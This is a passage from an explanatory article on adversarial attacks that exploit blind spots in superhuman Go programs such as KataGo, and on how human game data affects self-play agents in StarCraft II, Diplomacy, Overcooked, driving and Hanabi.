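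The original adversary could not beat the December network at all. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days against a succession of new KataGo releases. It then won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, although they estimate that the network is superhuman with only 64 visits. The new adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeds had left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to be more exact.

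In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from the gift attack to KataGo's training. Both attacks soon stopped working, but Tseng and colleagues produced another successful adversary with only 293 GPU-days of further training. It built a bigger, oblong ring.

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
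| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The seeds worked well against attacks that KataGo had trained on and much less well against new ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute the earlier figure of 1,098 GPU-days to an overlong training schedule and bad luck, so the drop to 293 does not necessarily mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat. The bigger ring was also easier for a person to copy. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine used it to beat the December network on his third try, at 4,096 visits. He had needed more than 20 tries to win with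 the fixed inner shape, at only 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent is a small share of training, and KataGo's developers kept it small partly to preserve the program's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues were willing to sacrifice some strength for a better defence. They started from the undefended KataGo network of June 2022 and the original adversary, and repeated the following steps for nine rounds:

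1. The defender trains on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself. In the games against the adversary it learns only from its own moves, so they provide about a tenth of the data.
2. When the defender's win rate against that adversary levels off, its training stops.
3. The adversary trains against a frozen copy of the new defender, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a limit on computation.

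This design avoids a weakness of seeded starts, where both sides may miss the capture. Here the adversary carries it out, so the defender learns from the right result.

Judging from its total training, the defender also learned from roughly six million positions in games against adversaries. If one human game in a thousand contains a vulnerable ring, the games that trained AlphaGo would include about 29,000 positions from games with such a ring, or one two-hundredth as many.

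At 256 visits, each new defender won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on. The defenders rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary was playing a strategy that loses to amateurs. They also still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because games from every round stayed in their training data.

The final defender still lost to new attacks. The ninth adversary, which had trained against it, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never met the intermediate defenders:

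- One started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet attack rings. It arrived at rings anyway, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. As *Iterated adversarial training* describes, it gets the defender to build part of the ring from pairs of stones with a gap between them, a shape that is usually very hard to cut. It then threatens to cut one of the gaps, and by connecting there the defender fills the ring's last spare liberty.
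- The other started from the finished original adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passes for its first few moves, for reasons that remain unclear.

The defence helped, particularly when the defender had time to search. The original adversary had beaten undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. But the final defender was somewhat weaker at normal Go, losing about two games in three to the network it started from.

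The nine rounds also show how easily a defence can look better than it is. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders, but the ninth adversary beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little.

Most of the compute went into finding the attacks. The nine adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used by the nine defenders. A source of varied rings that needed less compute would therefore be valuable, but ordinary human games are a poor source because competent players rarely build rings.

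### A transformer that learned by self-play

Both of these defences kept KataGo's convolutional design, which passes information mostly between neighbouring points. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer, which might make it easier to judge a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained one from random weights. They began with 4 layers, then moved to 8 and 16, and each larger network first learned from the smaller ones' self-play games. They used no human games. They also left out the custom starting positions from which KataGo begins 14% of its self-play games, because they didn't have KataGo's collection.

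The finished network took 563 GPU-days to train. At 65,536 visits its estimated Elo rating was 3,974, slightly above the highest rating that any human had reached. Its record against rings was no better than KataGo's:

- The original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.
- After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.
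- Pelrine, playing without computer help, also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack. Of the defended programs he attacked, he found it the easiest to beat this way.

These results rule out convolution as a necessary cause of the blind spot. They are less decisive about depth, since 16 layers may still be too few to work out the liberties of a very large ring. But a lack of depth should matter much less on small boards, and the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring on an 11-by-11 board for which the transformer's estimates were wrong. At 512 visits, it gave the losing side an average winning chance of 80%. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position was also correct, so more search could make up for the network's error in this case.

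The weakness could still come from the self-play loop, or from some more general limit on what neural networks learn from examples. The transformer also had no cyclic seeds, so its failure doesn't show that a transformer would learn badly from them. Tseng and colleagues mention another group's hybrid of the two designs, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

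The transformer's training history weakens the idea that more self-play eventually corrects such errors, as Silver says it did for AlphaGo's delusions. The transformer became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and the problem showed no sign of going away. A small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison did the same. Both became more vulnerable as they got stronger, perhaps because very weak networks don't play well enough to fall into the trap. AlphaZero trained for longer, so this doesn't show that self-play could never correct the error.

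### The gift attack

The December 2023 network had another weakness, unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by training an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on rings, against the December network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

The attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids a move if it would repeat an earlier board position. It works as follows:

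1. The adversary has a group that should die, with a single KataGo stone in the space where the group needs an eye.
2. KataGo adds a second stone next to the first, for no good reason.
3. The adversary captures both stones.
4. KataGo would normally recapture one stone at once, but this would restore the position from before the gift, so superko forbids it.
5. The adversary uses its next move to complete a second eye, and the group lives.

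In a sample game in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It gave away two stones at move 344 and revived a large group, then did the same on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves superko forbids, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions barely change when the superko rule changes. He also says the error is only two or three moves deep, which explains why search corrects it more easily than an error about a ring.

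Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The same shape and similar ones turn up fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, so superko doesn't matter and the shape is harmless. The network learns to treat the shape as harmless even in the rare cases where it isn't.

If he is right, ordinary human games could do more harm than good. Suppose the shape occurs in 10,000 training games and superko decides the outcome in ten of them. A network that always treats the shape as harmless is right 99.9% of the time. Adding another 10,000 human games with the same proportion of exceptions would provide ten more examples of the dangerous position, but also 9,990 more that support the network's mistake, and the network would still be right 99.9% of the time.

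Adding positions chosen because the gift is a mistake in them changes that proportion. After Wu added some of these positions to KataGo's training, the adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games. This is the best result so far from training on missing positions, but it's less conclusive than it looks because Tseng and colleagues trained their next adversary from one that already attacked rings, so they didn't check whether a new version of the gift attack would work.

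### Too few examples, too little variety, or the wrong rule

A shortage of rings in KataGo's training data is the simplest explanation for the surviving blind spot, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A few tenths of a percent of the data is a small share, and more seeds did reduce the win rates of known attacks. However, the nine-round defender got about a tenth of its data from attacks and still lost to new ones. If the shortage were the whole explanation, human games would help very little, since their benefit would be roughly proportional to the number of vulnerable rings they contain.

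Wu puts more weight on variety, because fights around a ring come in many kinds. Once an adversary finds one kind that wins, its training doesn't push it to find others, so it produces thousands of games with much the same ring. Training on those games doesn't cover most other kinds. The cyclic attacks in the table fit this account, since each new one changed the ring or the group inside it.

On this explanation, human games could help because the few vulnerable rings they contain come from many different players and situations, and a developer could start hundreds of self-play games from each ring. People can also search for rings deliberately. Online players did so and sent KataGo's developers new configurations, which added variety that the original adversary had not supplied. However, those configurations did not come from an archive of ordinary games.

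The network may instead learn a separate correction for each kind of ring and never learn to count liberties around rings in general. A person would recognize all these attacks as the same trick, usually answered by capturing the group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. If the network can't learn the general rule from examples, an attacker will keep finding rings that its corrections don't cover. Human games will then not help much, whether they are used to set the initial weights, kept in the training data throughout, or used as starting positions.

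There is some evidence that the learning generalises a little. Over the first four rounds of the nine-round experiment, the defenders steadily improved against an adversary they had never played, the one that beat the December 2023 network, but then they stopped improving against it. The ninth adversary had never played the December network but won 36% of its games against it at 4,096 visits. The two defended networks therefore shared some weaknesses, even though their developers had trained them on different collections of rings.

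Wang and colleagues examined how seeding training with cyclic positions changes KataGo's network. When they broke a ring by changing a stone or two, a few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently. Training on cyclic positions had altered the same parts in a similar way. This suggests that the network learned something about rings in general, beyond the particular boards it trained on. However, they examined only a handful of positions and did not establish that these parts cause the error.

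Too little variety and poor generalisation probably both contribute, because a network that generalises badly needs to see more kinds of cyclic position. To distinguish these causes from a simple shortage of examples, a developer could divide cyclic positions into kinds, train several copies of a network on different numbers of kinds while keeping the total number of games the same, and test each copy on kinds it had not seen. If errors fell as the number of kinds rose, variety would be the main problem. If they fell only when the total number of games rose, the network would need more examples of any kind. If neither helped, more data would not fix the weakness. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

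### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these attacks. In May 2024 its developers began releasing a larger series of networks, which Tseng and colleagues left out because their modified software couldn't run them. KataGo's training site lists more strong models from outside contributors in March and April 2026. In late August the main training run began switching to transformers for self-play, and its strongest network is now a transformer. In September the developers wrote that training problems were probably keeping the transformers weaker than they should be.

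If the developers have kept the cyclic seeds, the new networks combine a transformer with training on rings, two changes that researchers had mostly tested separately. They would also have had more training, because the run has now produced nearly three times as much data since the seeds were introduced as it had by the time of the May 2024 network.

But nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against these networks. KataGo's ratings can't replace such a test because they come only from games between its own networks. The May 2024 network is the most recent one with a published result against a newly trained adversary, and it lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits.

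## Human data in StarCraft, Diplomacy and cooperative games

In several other games, researchers have trained similar agents with and without human data, a comparison that is missing in Go. Human data often helped a great deal, especially when it kept influencing the agent throughout training. But most of these studies tested agents with people or humanlike programs, not against an adversary that looks for blind spots.

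### How AlphaStar used human replays

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, while each sees only part of what the other is doing. It is the closest comparison to Go in this section because it is also a two-player zero-sum game. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that its program, also called AlphaStar, was the first to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without game restrictions. It ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

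Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why self-play struggles to find new strategies in this game. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, so training discourages aircraft. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

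AlphaStar therefore learned from 971,000 replays of games by the top 22% of players. It used them in three ways:

- **Initial weights.** The network first learned to predict the players' actions, then trained further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players.
- **A lasting penalty.** During the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent paid a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network.
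- **Strategy targets.** The program picked a replay at random and noted the first 20 units and buildings, along with what the player had built over the whole game. The agent sometimes received extra reward for matching them.

Like seeded starts, the targets lead the agent into situations it wouldn't choose for itself, but the agent has to reach those situations through its own play.

### Removing the human data

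Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three factions. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" and "Elite" opponents score 418 and 603.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Human initial weights, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
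| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and strategy targets | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy opponent. Go programs routinely learn to play well from random weights, but this agent failed to. Much of the benefit of human data in StarCraft was therefore that it got learning started at all, which Go programs don't need help with.

The middle rows are more relevant to Go. Reinforcement learning from human initial weights gained only 84 points over plain imitation, but with the penalty it gained 464. This is consistent with later training overwriting what an agent learned from human games unless something preserves it. However, the penalty may also have helped by making learning more stable. The experiment did not measure how much each agent forgot, and it did not include an agent with the penalty but random initial weights.

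The choice of test opponents also favoured human data. The opponents were earlier AlphaStar agents, all of which had learned from human replays, and some had trained to follow hand-picked human strategies. An agent that had practised against humanlike strategies would naturally do better against these opponents.

### What the league of exploiters added

AlphaStar trained in a league, a growing collection of agents and their past versions. Its main agents played about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league, choosing the ones they found hardest to beat. If an agent beats an opponent in a share x of their games, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to

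(1 − x)ᵖ

where p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats 20% of the time is 64 times as likely to come up as one that it beats 90% of the time.

The league also contained two kinds of agent designed to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Neither kind had to play well against other opponents, much like the adversary that beat KataGo. The main agents then trained against these exploiters and had to learn to counter them.

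In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Exploiters thus added 284 points beyond what the human data had contributed. They also made the league much harder to exploit. Its score against other leagues, when each used its best mixture of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

Both kinds of exploiter started from the human-trained network and periodically reset to it, so they were probably best at finding weaknesses fairly close to human play. KataGo's adversary started from random weights and found a plan that no human player is known to have tried. AlphaStar's results against people don't settle whether such a plan exists in StarCraft, because it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games don't directly measure how easily an opponent could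 exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player needs 18 to win, which is hard without help from others. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

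In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. They began with a two-player version of the game, which is zero-sum like Go. After a correction for luck, DORA averaged 78% against five leading players, including the one ranked first.

They then trained an exploiter that won 90.5% of its games against DORA. So DORA, like KataGo, was superhuman but still very easy for a specialised opponent to beat. The comparison is not exact, because hidden simultaneous moves make a fixed agent easier to exploit. The exploiter also started from DORA's own networks and could look up how likely DORA was to choose each move.

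In the seven-player game, DORA did badly against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human data, and SearchBot did even worse against six copies of DORA. An agent as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0% and SearchBot scored 1.1%.

### Why self-play settles on its own conventions

Suppose Austria and Italy can capture a province if one attacks and the other supports, and it doesn't matter which does which. In early self-play games, Italy happens to attack slightly more often than it supports. Austria then does slightly better by supporting, which gives Italy more reason to attack, and soon Italy always attacks and Austria always supports. In another training run, Austria happens to attack more often at first, and the roles end up reversed. In both runs, the two countries learn to coordinate perfectly. But if Austria from the first run plays with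 Italy from the second, both support, so they fail to capture the province.

DORA shows signs of this. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained it a second time from different random weights, a single copy from one run scored 7.5% against six from the other, and 3.2% with the roles reversed. DORA therefore had trouble with any group that had settled on different habits, so its lack of human data only partly explains its trouble with humanlike agents.

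Perfect play in a two-player zero-sum game does not depend on such agreements. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a balanced game will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With more players or a shared goal, there is no such guarantee, even with unlimited computation, because two groups that each play well by their own conventions can fail when their members play together.

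Starting from human-trained weights seems to help for a while. Bakhtin and colleagues trained one agent from human-trained networks and let self-play change them freely. It scored 20.5% against six copies of SearchBot after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000, a drop small enough to be chance. Another version, which always took its candidate moves from the original human-trained network during training, scored 36.3% after 50,000 updates but only 28.4% after 300,000. Because longer training made even this version worse at playing with humanlike opponents, Bakhtin and colleagues stopped its training early.

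### Diplodocus and the lasting human influence

A second project produced Diplodocus, an agent that never loses touch with human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gave it a search that weighs how good a move looks against how likely a person would be to play it. Once the search has run long enough, the probability of move a is roughly proportional to

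τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ is a fixed network trained to imitate people, Q is the expected score and λ sets how closely to follow people. If λ is 0.1, a move that adds 0.1 to the expected score becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to its rivals, as human habits alone would make it. If λ is 0.0001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, and human habits hardly matter.

For most of the game, Diplodocus models the players as having various values of λ in this range, but chooses its own moves using the lowest. It therefore predicts that others will play more or less like people, and chooses the best moves it can given those predictions.

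The study tested agents in games with a mixed population of other programs. Those in the table used the same network design.

| Agent | Use of human data in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Initial weights | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Initial weights, and human candidate moves throughout | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Lasting pull towards human play | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker lasting pull | 29% |

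Starting from weights trained on human data added two points, which is within the margin of error, while the lasting human influence added far more. Diplodocus also used a different search when it played, but it kept a large lead over DORA and DNVI in a separate test where all the agents used the same search. In that test, DORA and DNVI got worse at predicting human moves during training, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate.

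Results against people were similar. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, each game had one agent and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, compared with 13% for DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

An earlier experiment had already shown signs of the problem with initial weights. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further by self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, self-play made the agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

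### Cooking with human partners

In a fully cooperative game, both players receive the same score, so a partner's unexpected move hurts both. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked* to study this. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it on a plate. The study used five kitchen layouts.

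Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each layout and trained a model to imitate half of them. They then trained an agent to work with this model and compared it with agents trained only with themselves or with one another. With 60 human partners, the agent trained with the human model did better in three layouts and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

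The self-play agents failed in simple ways. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, where the cooks walk around a ring, they moved as if everybody would go the same way and kept bumping into people who didn't.

Carroll and colleagues noted that their human model, which was more erratic than a self-play partner, may have helped only by leading the agent into a wider range of situations. They thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. If it is right, the agent needed better state coverage, and human data was only one way to provide it.

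### How much of the problem was coverage

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this explanation with seeded starts and no human data. They trained ten agents separately and repeated the following steps:

1. Every agent plays with every other agent, and the program stores every tenth position.
2. Each agent then trains only with itself, but its games start from the stored positions.

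The agents never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions. The table compares agents' scores when paired with a copy of themselves and when paired with a separately trained partner, in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play had trouble.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy, other partner | Seeded self-play: own copy, other partner |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214, 96 | 269, 198 |
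| Forced Coordination | 199, 138 | 200, 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163, 59 | 184, 140 |

Seeded starts more than doubled the scores with unfamiliar partners in two kitchens and nearly removed the gap in the third. Much of the apparent failure to cooperate was an inability to handle unfamiliar positions. However, Gessler and colleagues tested this with artificial partners, and people may create situations that none of the ten agents did.

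They also give a small example of a failure caused only by poor coverage. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob doesn't need to know her habits. But a Bob trained by self-play sees only the bulbs his own Alice lights, and he fails with a different Alice. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random always guesses correctly.

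Gessler and colleagues made a new version of the game in which players have different information and sometimes need to work out a way to communicate it. Even agents that had seen all the relevant positions could not coordinate well in its kitchens.

### Varied artificial partners

Other researchers have replaced human data with a variety of artificial partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play and saved each at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 saved versions. In a study with 114 people, it delivered more soup than an agent trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

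When paired with a program that imitated people, the agent made 10.6 deliveries per game if its training had included unskilled partners, but only 4.7 if all its training partners had been fully trained. This is some support for keeping weak players' games in a human archive, since an agent that has trained only with competent partners is unprepared for weaker ones. However, the comparison with human data was not very demanding, because the rival agent's model of human play had learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen.

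Later studies have extended the approach. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with varied, imperfect artificial partners also helped agents work with 40 human participants. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. Their agent scored highest in tests with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in, even though most of the comparison agents had trained in them. None of the comparison agents in this part of the study had used human data, so the result shows that variety helps but not whether adding human data would help further.

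Training with artificial partners can still miss things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of *Overcooked* with both tomatoes and onions. A person wants to make tomato soup, but an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method spoils it by adding onions. All the agent's training partners had tried to maximise the score, so none had insisted on tomatoes, and more partners of the same kind would not have helped.

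### Half an hour of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human data is enough when training simulated drivers. They trained the drivers by self-play from random weights, with a penalty that kept them close to a model of human driving. Human data therefore had a lasting influence but did not supply the initial weights.

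They tested the drivers in traffic replayed from recordings of real people. Without human data, the driver caused a collision in 2.1% of tests. A model based on 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%, and 30 hours did no better, at 0.8%. But with human data the drivers went off the road more often, in 1.4% of tests, up from 0.6%, so the share of trips completed without an accident barely changed. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the driver being tested, which makes the test somewhat artificial.

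A small amount of human data is less useful without self-play. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that agents trained only to imitate a limited set of human games scored zero in 70.92% of three-player games, compared with 0.27% after reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play. The agents learned what people usually do by imitating the human games, and they learned through self-play to recover when a game went differently.

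### What carries over to Go and chess

The problem with conventions does not arise in Go, because a Go player has no partner to coordinate with. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human replies badly. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for 8 points, but both players get 1 if the human makes a mistake. A self-play agent's poor results with human partners are therefore not evidence that a Go program trained only by self-play will play badly against human opponents.

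The competitive example assumes that the agent judges the position correctly after the human's odd move. The theory's guarantee applies only to a perfect player, and neither KataGo nor DORA was one. KataGo misjudges the position when odd moves lead to a large ring of stones, and DORA's loss to its exploiter in the two-player game shows that the problem is not limited to Go.

The findings about coverage are more useful. The agents in *Overcooked* failed in positions that their own play never reached. Starting them from positions in games between agents with different habits helped, even though they had no human moves to copy. But Go programs trained separately by the same method all misjudge large rings of stones, so games between them would seldom include the positions that their self-play misses.

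Keeping an agent close to human play throughout training could even make those positions rarer. Diplodocus's search favours moves that people make and models its opponents as favouring them too. A Go program trained this way would get almost no practice against the cyclic attack.

The driving result has a similar limit. Half an hour of recordings can teach an agent drivers' common habits, but an event that happens once in 1,000 hours has only about a one in 2,000 chance of appearing in those recordings. A small sample of human Go games would probably contain no vulnerable rings either.

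AlphaStar offers the most direct test of whether human data protects an agent against such play. Researchers could train a new exploiter from scratch against each of the versions trained with and without the penalty and strategy targets. The published exploiters all began from human play, and none of the ablations measured how much training it takes to beat each version. AlphaStar did so badly without human data that an exploiter with random initial weights might never learn StarCraft well enough to win, so the experiment would be easier to run in Go.
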